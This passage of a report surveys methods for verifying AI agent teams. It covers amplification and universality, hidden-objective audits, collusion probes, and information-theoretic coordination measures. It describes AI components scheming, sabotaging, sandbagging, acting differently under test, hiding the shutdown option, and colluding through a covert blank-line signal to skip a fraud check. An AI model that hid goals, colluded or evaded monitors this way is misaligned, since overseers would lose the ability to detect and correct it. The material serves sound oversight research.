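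Suppose Q has N = 16 sub-questions, one of which is Q′. The mixture can reach Q′ by using the sub-question method (probability 1/2), drawing Q (probability µ(Q)) and picking Q′ from the 16 (probability 1/16). This route contributes µ(Q)/32 to µ(Q′). If it were the only route, Q′ would be log₂ 32 = 5 bits more complex than Q, so dividing Q would have made matters worse.

Usually, though, other questions lead to Q′ too. For example, someone might ask when an event happened in order to decide whether it caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Adding up the routes from all such questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on gives

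µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

If 32 equally likely questions lead to Q′, they cancel out the factor of 32, and Q′ is no more complex than Q. If 64 do, Q′ is at least one bit simpler. So for Q′ to be no more complex than Q, someone who sees only Q′ must be unable to narrow the original question to fewer than about 32 possibilities, which means Q′ leaves out about 5 bits of information about it. A ticket that quotes the manager's whole request leaves out nothing, so the worker that reads it is as exposed to attack as the manager was.

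Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and hoped for a better one.

The scheme also depends on the simplest questions containing no attacks, which somebody has to test. Christiano considered the case where the agent is a thoughtful AI researcher. One tester who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten testers produce 2 million. He guessed that testers looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which would make their 2 million questions equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random ones. He therefore thought it easy to test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He felt fairly safe relying on there being no attacks among that many questions, but unsafe relying on there being none among 10³⁰.

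Testing a language model takes less labour. At a tenth of a cent per answer, 10⁸ answers would cost $100,000, but a person or a program would still have to recognise the answers in which the model had stopped cooperating.

Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), estimated how much an input could contain under such limits. If there are 10⁸ possible inputs, each can hold about 10 words of ordinary English or 6 pixels of a coarse grey image. With 10³⁰, each can hold about 38 words or 24 pixels. With so few possible inputs, one could write down a person's answer to each and replace the person with a lookup table. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that this version of amplification could do it. Most of the tickets in the billing team's queue would be too long for these limits.

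For security amplification to work, Christiano wrote, somebody has to do five things:

1. Define a procedure for breaking questions down.
2. Define a suitable measure of complexity.
3. Show that every question above the basic level k₀ breaks into strictly simpler pieces.
4. Show that every question below that level is safe.
5. Show that the group is corrigible as long as all its members are.

He offered at least a sketch of a solution to the first four problems but left open the fifth, the inference from the parts to the whole. Even perfect solutions to the first four would show only that nothing a member reads can turn it against the group. The members could still ask what the company wants, then what best achieves it, and hide the cancel button.

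### What small pieces leave out

Dividing questions so finely also makes the system less capable. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who became one of the programme's closest critics, used translation as an example. People who have learned French from many examples cannot state everything they know, and may be able to use that knowledge only when they read a whole sentence. If no member of a group is allowed to see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds of amplification, the system may retain no knowledge of French and have to rely on a dictionary.

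Christiano accepted this loss. He hoped that a group of such limited agents could still learn what it needed from outside sources, including human experts, but he considered it an open question whether a large enough group could become arbitrarily capable.

Dai then asked Christiano to show how a group of agents would interpret a sentence about some undisciplined children in a class who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". In Christiano's outline, an agent tries each way of splitting the sentence in two, asks other agents what the halves could mean, and asks how plausible each combination of meanings is. This would find one reading fairly directly. Finding the other, that undisciplined children in the class tended to be unable to sit still, might require searching a very large collection of text.

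Dai also asked how the group would learn from a bad translation. When a neural network makes an error in training, standard methods calculate how much each of its internal numbers contributed. In a huge tree of small questions, the error could be anywhere, and no member knows enough to recognise a wrong translation. One suggestion was to start with the corrected answer and ask, at each step, which of the smaller answers would have had to be different. Dai was not convinced this would work, because an error could come from how a member combined the answers. A verifier tracing a harmful release back through the billing team's tickets would have the same difficulty.

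Some informal evidence suggests that groups can recover abilities of this kind. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue over what an image shows. One debater might say that it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then defend this by describing the lines that form an ear. The argument narrows to a single pixel, the only part of the image the judge may look at. Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. That suggests a group could identify the image even if each member saw almost none of it, but three rounds among people who wanted to explore the idea are weak evidence.

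Dai's main objection was that corrigibility, like French, may depend on knowledge that people can't fully explain. To help someone, a person forms a picture of them, works out what their request means and weighs it against their other wishes, and does much of this without being able to say how. A group whose members each handle only small pieces of a task would lose this knowledge and take every instruction too literally. The group could try to learn from an outside expert, but an attack could corrupt an expert who saw large pieces, and an expert who saw only small ones could not use their full knowledge. Dai concluded that there was no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

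Christiano replied that he meant something narrower by "corrigible". Dai had described an AI that is told to make money and secretly breaks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano counted this as incompetence, but said the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the break-in because it expected the user to stop it. He thought that an agent could avoid incorrigible behaviour without knowing much about people, and that its users could correct its other mistakes as it learned. Dai acknowledged misunderstanding the term, and Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive.

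The narrower meaning of corrigibility is closer to what the verifier is looking for, since a group that hides things to avoid correction is pursuing a goal, while one that blunders may not be. But it guarantees less, because a billing team that is corrigible in this sense could still do serious damage by mistake. Neither Dai nor Christiano showed whether even this kind of corrigibility holds when a group divides its work into very small pieces.

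### An overseer that knows what its parts know

Christiano also studied what an overseer would need to catch a harmful component. *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent that rewards the actions of a weaker one. The stronger agent can miss misconduct because the weaker one may know something about its own action that the overseer does not. For example, an AI system that writes stories might copy a passage from an obscure book. Even an overseer that is more capable in every respect could miss this unless it searched every book. The rewards encourage the right behaviour only if the overseer's estimates are so good that the weaker agent cannot foresee the overseer's mistakes.

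Christiano proposed solving this by requiring the overseer to know everything the agent knows. He named this property ascription universality in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). We find out what the overseer believes by asking it. A hidden sub-agent might lie, so the definition also counts any belief we could reasonably ascribe to a computation from its behaviour or workings. For instance, if a program outputs 1 for some number, and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, we can say it knows the number is prime. When there are several reasonable ways to ascribe beliefs to a program, the overseer has to do at least as well as all of them.

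The overseer cannot be more accurate about everything, since even a poor reasoner sometimes guesses right. The definition therefore asks whom we would trust. Let E stand for our own expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for those we ascribe to the computation. The overseer's beliefs "dominate" the computation's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

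E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

The overseer passes the test if, whatever we learn about what it and the other agent believe, our best estimate of X is the one we expect the overseer to have. Suppose X is the share of customer accounts that a new release will expose. The overseer expects 2%, and the billing worker's behaviour implies that it expects 30%. If learning the second figure would make us raise our estimate above 2%, the worker probably knows something that the overseer has missed, and the overseer fails the test.

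An overseer that passed would leave a hidden sub-agent little room for deception. Suppose the billing worker plants a back door in the code and has good reason to think that it will work. Anyone who learned this would expect more accounts to be exposed, so an overseer that passes the test must already have taken the back door into account. The same reasoning applies to rewards:

1. The overseer rewards each action according to how much good it expects the action to do.
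2. The worker picks the action with the higher reward, so the overseer expects that action to do more good than the alternative.
3. We trust the overseer's expectations whatever we learn about the worker's, so we should expect the same.

The argument assumes that the worker keeps choosing whatever would have earned the most reward, even in situations unlike those in its training. It also does not cover a worker that behaves well now but will turn harmful after some future event, because the worker may contain no information yet about that change.

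Universality covers groups as well as single components, because a computation can be any process, including one that spans several components. *Towards formalizing universality* mentions that in a large group of people, selection among spreading ideas might produce systems with something like beliefs of their own, and a universal overseer would have to match those beliefs too. In principle, it would also have to know whatever knowledge about hiding the cancel button can be ascribed to the billing team's chain of tickets, even though no worker has that knowledge. Universality is the only one of the tests that covers all four routes to a hidden sub-agent with a single condition.

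### How much the condition asks for

No fixed overseer can match every possible computation, since some computation will always be more complex than the overseer. *Towards formalizing universality* therefore allows the overseer, written A[C], to grow with the computation C that it oversees. Ideally, A[C] would be only slightly more powerful than C. In the practical version, the overseer can also look inside C, for example at its training data and internal activity.

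The definition still has three weaknesses. First, it does not say exactly which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable. Second, it guarantees only that we do not expect to be deceived, so we still could be. Third, whether an overseer meets it depends on who is judging. If Bob knows things that Alice does not, the overseer may pass when Alice judges its answers and fail when Bob does. Christiano thought the second weakness was tolerable because a method that removes our reasons to expect harm has dealt with the worry that prompted the work.

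Hubinger also pointed out that training might search for ways to deceive an overseer and store only the results in the finished model, much like a table of responses. It would then be hard to ascribe any belief about deception to the model, so the overseer could pass the test without noticing anything wrong. The overseer therefore has to match the knowledge ascribable to the whole training process, which is a much larger computation than the model.

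Dai asked whether all this amounts to reverse engineering. If an overseer has to work out how a trained model reaches its conclusions, overseeing the model could be nearly as hard as programming it by hand, and developers who skipped that work would have an advantage. Christiano answered that the overseer needs to know only which facts the model has learned. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Fitting the line is much easier than choosing its slope by hand, yet the fitted line probably contains no facts that the user doesn't know.

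Christiano and Dai also discussed how far an overseer may trust a method because it has worked before. Suppose a component has produced a long list of mathematical claims, and every one the overseer could check was true. Christiano thought the overseer could usually trust the rest, unless the component was telling the truth to earn trust it meant to exploit later, since its record would look the same. Dai objected that the overseer might have to give nearly even odds to the possibility that the claims are true only where it can check them, which is far too risky for a system that relies on many such judgements. Christiano replied that a component with that flaw would probably not cause a catastrophe unless it was also actively steering the system towards one. The overseer would then still have to detect a hidden goal, which is the problem universality was supposed to solve.

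If the overseer is itself a large group, it could also contain a hidden sub-agent. To address this, Christiano proposed a filter, in which the group checks a record of its own work. The group looks for the best argument that something in the record is harmful, judges that argument, and runs this check three times. Suppose a piece of work goes wrong with probability ε = 10⁻⁶, and a check takes ten times as much work and so goes wrong with probability 10⁻⁵. If the three checks fail independently, the probability that at least two fail is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. As with voting, the calculation does not hold for an input that misleads every check in the same way. *Universality and the “Filter”* (2021) refined the definition of universality to explain this method.

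### What became of the programme

Little work on these ideas followed. Christiano later added a note to his account of security amplification, saying that meta-execution could not work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible. Someone later searched LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, and found one passing reference to either term in three years. One reply restated Yudkowsky's first step, that a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents need not behave well. Hubinger and others admired universality, but very few people publicly criticized or developed it.

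Companies have built agent teams that break most of the programme's rules. The billing workers read long documents, edit shared files and see one another's work. These inputs are easily large enough to contain an attack, and a worker that falls for one can pass it on. The same access also lets a worker see what its task is for, which Yudkowsky's people in the room could not. A verifier therefore cannot rely on Christiano's argument for such a team, even if every worker has passed its tests.

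The overseer can be required to be informed even when the components are not small, so a company could try to get closer to meeting this demand with the agents it already has. *Towards formalizing universality* suggests giving the overseer the component's training data and tools for interpreting its internal activity, or training the two together. Christiano did not expect any of these arrangements to achieve universality without further ideas. But even partial access would give the overseer evidence, independent of the component's own answers, about what the component knows.

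## Looking for hidden objectives inside the components

The tests for a single component can find only the goals on the verifier's list. An audit is a structured search for unintended objectives that does not require such a list. The auditor looks for odd behaviour in a component, such as the billing worker, and then for an aim that would explain it.

### How an audit runs

An auditor's methods depend on their access to the model. A company that rents a model from its developer can usually only send messages and read the replies. A company that runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can also record the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Normally only the developer can search the training data.

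Interviews take the least effort, so it makes sense to start with them. A model with a hidden objective may deny it, so auditors also change the form of the conversation, for example by having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had learned to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. When it had to write users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found that it favoured those from Anthropic.

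Next, the auditor tests the component on many realistic tasks. Anthropic uses a program called Petri, in which a language model turns short instructions into long test conversations. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an audit with Anthropic's usual settings produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 instructions. An auditor with access to the training data can also look for examples that would have rewarded the odd behaviour. For the billing worker, these might be programming exercises with faulty tests.

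Examining activations usually takes the most work. A sparse autoencoder splits them into features that people can often name, such as criticism of government. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool in which one model turns an activation into a short text and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training favours texts that let the second model succeed. The texts sometimes contain invented details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and checks them by other methods.

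The auditor also has to decide what counts as a hidden objective. If the billing worker returns a wrong value to satisfy a faulty test, even every time, that doesn't refute the claim that the team contains no hidden sub-agent unless a goal produces the pattern. An auditor who suspects such a goal can pass it to the verifier as a new candidate for the adaptation test.

### Blind auditing games

To measure how well audits work, researchers plant an objective in a model and ask auditors to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), the planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, by exploiting their biases. As a result, the model developed dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions.

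*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers planted the same aim in an open-weight model. They trained it on artificial documents and demonstrations of the behaviour, then trained it not to reveal the aim.

Four teams investigated the original model, and three of them found the aim. Those three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it.

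Access to the training data seems to have mattered a lot. When Anthropic later had an automated auditor play the same game, earlier interpretability tools helped by letting the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the data that caused it. Without the data, the auditor won less than 3% of the time with those tools, and 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders. A company looking for an unplanned objective is closer to the position of the auditor without the data, since there may be no particular data that caused the objective.

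Finding the habits is easier than finding the aim behind them. Shenoy and colleagues built an introspection adapter, a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned, and trained it on about 600 models with known planted behaviours. The open-weight copy of the Marks model described 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but its descriptions never included the aim of pleasing reward models.

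Treutlein and colleagues ran a game closer to a real audit. They trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. One researcher had two hours to study Petri's output and classified all five correctly. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

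Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had also sabotaged openly in some conversations, and Petri had nearly always flagged those conversations individually, but averaging over thousands of others hid the evidence. An auditor of the billing team should therefore read the most suspicious conversations in full rather than rely on a team-wide score.

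Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide their behavior, so their result covers only an easy case. In a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another team tried to identify them. Shenoy and colleagues report that none of ten detection methods reliably identified these models. A later version of the introspection adapter gave a weak signal. With it attached, 33.0% of answers from the models trained to underperform described deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not underperform.

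### Detection rates of automated auditors

Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an automated auditor can start afresh every time. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 target models for such auditors to investigate. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, and each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. In one behaviour, which resembles the billing worker's, the model writes the expected test answers into its code and presents the result as a complete solution.

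The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that is much less capable than the best models of late 2026. It investigates a target, makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeds if any guess is right. The table gives its success rate with different tools, averaged over all the targets. The last row comes from Shenoy and colleagues and the others from Sheshadri and colleagues.

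| Tool given to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Having the model write users' messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Introspection adapter | 59% |

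The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the auditor rarely used them well. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best method at 53%, not 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be much smaller than they report.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. The tools averaged 51.3% success on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They averaged 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on that group.

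A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the auditor. For the model that wrote test answers into its code, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor asked only general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A verifier should test the auditor and its tools together.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a higher detection rate for an earlier automated auditor, which uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. Ten behaviours are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

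None of these percentages comes with a false-alarm rate. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and an auditor that must make ten guesses would accuse a harmless model too. *Telling FIBS* (2026) fixes the false-alarm rate at 2%. At that setting, an activation oracle caught only 6% of one model's lies about its hidden goal of underperforming at mathematics. For seven other models, it caught between 13% and 99%.

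### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose the company thinks there is a 5% chance that the billing worker has a hidden objective. Its audit would detect one 75% of the time, the success rate of the four human teams, and would raise a false alarm for 10% of harmless workers. Out of 10,000 such workers, 500 would have a hidden objective and 125 of them would pass. Of the 9,500 harmless workers, 8,550 would pass. The chance that a worker with a clean audit has a hidden objective is therefore

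125 / (125 + 8,550) = 1.4%

In general, if p is the chance before the audit, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

P(hidden objective | clean audit) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The result depends strongly on d. The table keeps p at 5% and f at 10%, and treats a correct guess in AuditBench as a detection:

| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance after a clean audit |
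|---|---|---|
| 75% | three of four human teams | 1.4% |
| 58% | best chat-based tool in AuditBench | 2.4% |
| 22% | average on AuditBench's hardest models | 4.4% |
| 10% | assumed for an objective spread over several components | 5.0% |

In the last row, the audit gives the company no information, because it raises an alarm for 10% of workers whether or not they have a hidden objective. This could easily happen with the three billing workers that keep releases moving by skipping checks. An auditor who examined the test worker alone would see it keeping the tests fast, as its instructions require.

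Even hidden objectives inside single components are harder to rule out for a whole team. Suppose nine components ran on nine independently trained models, each with a 5% chance of a hidden objective. The chance that at least one model had such an objective would be 37% before any audits. If all nine models passed audits with the 75% detection rate, that chance would fall to 12%. If all nine were harmless, there would be a 61% chance of at least one false alarm. Nine copies of one model share the same weights, so much of a single audit would apply to all of them, but the auditor would still have to test each role with its own instructions and tools.

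Two clean audits with independent errors would lower the 5% to about 0.4%, but a second audit that tested only the same situations as the first would add much less evidence.

### Reading several components at once

Suppose two billing workers have secretly agreed to approve each other's code. An auditor might detect the agreement by comparing their activations while they work together. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a probe, a simple classifier that identifies a property from a model's activations.

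Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts. In the first, four agents form a committee and vote on one of two options, in 50 scenarios from fields such as medicine and finance. In half of the runs, the researchers tell some of the agents to steer the vote towards a worse option and give them a private channel. The probe learns which direction d in the space of activations best separates colluding agents from honest ones. Agent j, with activations z_j, then gets the score

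s_j = z_j · d

Rose and colleagues combine the four agents' scores in five ways. Suppose the scores are 2.2, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.1. The highest score is 2.2, and the average of the top two minus the average of the bottom two is 2.0. If the second agent had scored 0.1 instead, the highest score would still be 2.2, but the difference would fall to about 1.2. The highest score is therefore better suited to finding one suspicious agent, and the difference to finding a pair. No method is known to work best for every group size and signal strength.

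The other two parts of NARCBench test whether a probe trained only on committees works in other settings. One has six kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news stories. The other is a blackjack game in which one player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk.

The researchers measure accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. All four open-weight models they tested reached 1.00 on committees. On blackjack, the best method for each model reached 0.99 or 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read only the conversations, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs even after seeing examples from the committee task.

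The other six tasks were harder. The best method caught only 38% of colluding runs in these tasks, using a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of honest runs.

In all these runs, the researchers had told the agents to collude, but a hidden sub-agent would not have such instructions. Rose and colleagues therefore also tried a task in which two agents check each other's work. A bug stops them from sending enough information for a proper check, but they sometimes approve the work anyway. At least one agent did so in 229 of 480 rounds, and agents mentioned colluding in only 2 of those. The table shows how well the committee-trained methods did:

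| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | the highest score | 0.49 |
| Asymmetry Probe | the spread and average of the scores | 0.50 |
| Deception Split | the gap between the highest and lowest scores | 0.51 |
| Activation Alignment | how similar the agents' activations are | 0.64 |
| Sorted Concatenation | all the agents' activations, in order of score | 0.73 |

The three methods that use only the scores did no better than chance. Some agents may have judged the work badly, in which case there was no collusion to detect.

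### What the collusion probes detect

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, argue that such probes mostly detect that an agent was told to collude, not that it decided to. They reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, running 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 discussions without collusion. Some of the discussions without collusion resembled it in one respect, such as agents coordinating in private for honest reasons. They found three pitfalls that can make a probe look better than it is.

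First, a monitor that scores a discussion after the vote can read the result. A rule that checked only whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990. Before the vote, the rule detected nothing, and the AUROC of language models that read the conversation fell from 0.97 to 0.67. Scoring every attempt before the vote, including failed ones, controls for this.

Another problem is that probes in earlier tests could succeed by recognising the instruction to collude, which every colluder and no honest agent had received. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Another published type of detector, which detects unusual activations, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

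Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with the refusers among its honest examples. The probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input. The full prompts also differed by a note saying that the refuser had declined, which the probe could have used. Some of the fall may have occurred because removing text gave the probe unfamiliar input.

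The last pitfall is comparing a probe with a monitor that reads only the public conversation, without first estimating how much any reader of that conversation could detect. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a classifier that knew every agent's public position in every round caught 5% of attempts, while the probe trained with refusers caught 86%. The probe's advantage came largely from access to the instruction, which the public conversation did not contain.

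Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision to collude itself by giving agents identical instructions and letting each choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices separated agents that colluded from those that refused in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. It still reached 0.73 on the original colluders and refusers without the instruction. But the probe detected only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. At those rates, a clean result would lower a 5% chance of collusion to 2.8%.

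In another experiment, which came closer to a learned goal, the researchers trained the collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The probe trained with refusers achieved an AUROC of 0.995 in separating these agents from agents trained on honest coordination. At its original threshold, it flagged every run with the planted goal, but also 21% of runs with the honestly trained agents and 28% with the unmodified model. The probe trained on choices raised no false alarms but flagged only 14% of the runs with the planted goal. The probes may have detected some other trace of the training examples instead of the goal, and the experiment covered only ten scenarios.

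Mohsin and Rahman's probe performed at chance when they applied it to released examples of collusion that nobody had requested. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 on the same examples, because those agents had discussed the collusion openly. But in Rose and colleagues' 229 rounds, agents almost never mentioned collusion. A verifier should use both a probe and a text monitor, because either can miss what the other detects.

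For the billing team, the company would first need access to every worker's activations, which rules out most rented models. It would then need to set the threshold using its own team's honest work, because thresholds set on one task did not work well on others. If the team ran 1,000 harmless tasks a week, a 1% false-alarm rate would still produce about ten alarms to investigate. The probes would also probably miss an unread program, since the workers that handle its tickets have no information about a collusive goal.

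### Planted and unplanned objectives

Almost all of these detection rates come from objectives that researchers planted, and an unplanned objective may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations. An objective that arose gradually over a whole training run could be more spread out.

Planting can also make an objective harder to read. Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that what interpretability tools recover depends strongly on how the model was trained. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 such models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations partway through a model into words, tended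 to become more useful the more a model's abilities improved. They found the same pattern when they re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. But models that had learned their behaviour from artificial documents also had traces of it in their activations, which could make an audit unrealistically easy.

Some evidence comes from behaviour that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for a behaviour by teaching it. They train a small random share of a model's adjustable numbers on obvious examples. If the model already behaves that way in some situations, it should learn the behaviour more readily than a model that does not. They measure

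R = (score after training the small share) / (score after training all of it)

The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the adjustable numbers in training, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search by other researchers had not found in the model. The auditor does not need to know which situation triggers a behaviour, but must suspect the behaviour itself. Kane and colleagues already knew about the false claims, and they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. A tendency to make false claims is also not necessarily a goal.

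Shenoy and colleagues normally planted a behaviour in a copy of the model on which they had trained the adapter. With this setup, models described two test behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviour was in the model before they trained the adapter, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. An objective that a component acquired in its original training would be more like the second case.

An unplanned objective might also be less visible during a test than in normal work. Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of conversations with real users. Claude rarely stated this suspicion. If the billing worker behaved better when it suspected a test, the audit would overstate how well it behaves in the shop. The auditor can partly check this by comparing the test conversations with records of the worker's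 ordinary tasks.

Nobody can calculate a detection rate for unplanned objectives directly, because nobody knows how many the audits have missed. The company should therefore use several possible detection rates to calculate the chance that the worker has a hidden objective despite a clean result. With a 5% prior and a 10% false-alarm rate, that chance falls from 5% to 2.3% as the detection rate rises from 10% to 60%.

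## Measuring coordination in the parts' joint behaviour

A company that rents its models usually can't use activation probes, but it has records of what the agents did, such as when each one approved a change, skipped a check or edited a file. A pattern may show up only when someone compares several agents' records.

The simplest example is a rule called exclusive-or. Two people each toss a fair coin and write down 0 or 1. The result is 1 if their numbers differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees both numbers knows the result, but someone who sees only one learns nothing about it, because it is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

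Mutual information measures how much one thing tells us about another, in bits:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know X. A fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit, so in this example

- I(first number; result) = 1 − 1 = 0
- I(second number; result) = 1 − 1 = 0
- I(both numbers; result) = 1 − 0 = 1

Synergy is information about an outcome that several components carry jointly but none carries alone. Two billing workers could use it to hide a signal. One ends its daily notes with a blank line at random. The other adds or omits a blank line so that the two endings differ only on days when the workers should skip the fraud check. If they skip it at random on about half of all days, each worker's blank lines look random to an auditor who reads only that worker's notes.

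### Splitting up the information

In most real cases, components carry some information separately and some jointly. Partial information decomposition splits what two sources tell us about an outcome into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Red is the redundant information that both sources carry, Un₁ and Un₂ are the information that only X₁ or only X₂ carries, and Syn is the synergy. Also, I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁ and I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the parts separately. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), none of the many proposed definitions is best for every purpose.

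Suppose the company releases code only if two workers both approve it, and each approves half of all changes at random. The outcome has an uncertainty of 0.81 bits, and each worker's vote alone provides 0.31 bits of information about it. A common definition sets Red to the smaller of the two sources' separate contributions. Red is then 0.31 bits, neither worker has any unique information, and the synergy is 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.50 bits. Riedl and Rosas work through the same case with another definition, in which synergy is the amount someone could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either vote. The synergy is then 0.31 bits.

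A full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources, such as the nine billing components, because the number of terms grows too quickly as sources are added. Researchers therefore study pairs or triples of sources, or calculate one number for the balance between synergy and redundancy, though the two can cancel out in that number.

### A guessing game without communication

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether groups of agents have structure that their members lack. In the main experiments, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know the size of the group or what the others guessed. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

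Suppose the target is 137. If all ten agents use the same strategy and make the same guess, the total is always a multiple of ten, and the group may alternate between 130 and 140 without succeeding. To reach 137, some agents have to guess higher than others. For example, seven could guess 14 and three could guess 13.

Riedl recorded how far each guess was from an equal share of the target, which is 13.7 here. Call this X_k,t for agent k in round t, and let V_t be the group's error, the total minus the target. Riedl sorted these values into two categories, high and low, and calculated three measures that look one round ahead:

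1. Pair synergy is the Syn part of I(X_i,t, X_j,t; X_i,t+1, X_j,t+1), the information that two agents' current guesses carry about their next guesses. The group's score is the median over its 45 pairs.
2. The whole-group score is S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t; V_t+1). It is positive if the group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when added together.
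3. The triple score is G₃ = I₃ − I₂. I₃ is the information that three agents' guesses carry about the group's next error, and I₂ is the information from the best pair among them. The group's score is the median over its 120 triples.

### Comparing real records with shuffled ones

A positive score is not enough to show coordination, because unrelated things seem related in a short record. If X has a categories, Y has b and the record covers N rounds, unrelated X and Y will seem to share roughly (a − 1)(b − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. Three agents with two categories each have eight possible combinations. If the next error also has two categories, the agents would seem to carry about 7/(40 × 0.69) = 0.25 bits about it over 20 rounds, even if they carried none. This overestimate is larger in shorter games, and 23% of Riedl's groups finished before round ten.

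Riedl therefore compared each real record with shuffled copies, which have a similar bias. The p-value is the share, among the real record and its copies, that score at least as high as the real record. With 200 copies, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.

Shuffling the guesses among the agents within each round keeps the group's total for that round but removes stable roles. If agent 4 always guesses high, for example, the shuffled record won't show it. Shuffling each agent's own guesses across rounds keeps them with that agent but removes their order. Comparing the two can show whether a score depends on who does what or on when they do it.

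Riedl writes in the main text that the shuffle in time disrupts the alignment between agents. But the shuffle described in the appendix moves short blocks of rounds for all the agents together, which leaves them aligned within each round. A low p-value could therefore reflect each agent's own habits over time instead of a link between agents. Riedl partly addressed this by repeating the tests after removing each agent's steady trend, and again after subtracting the behaviour of simple programs that search for the number without coordinating.

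### What the groups did

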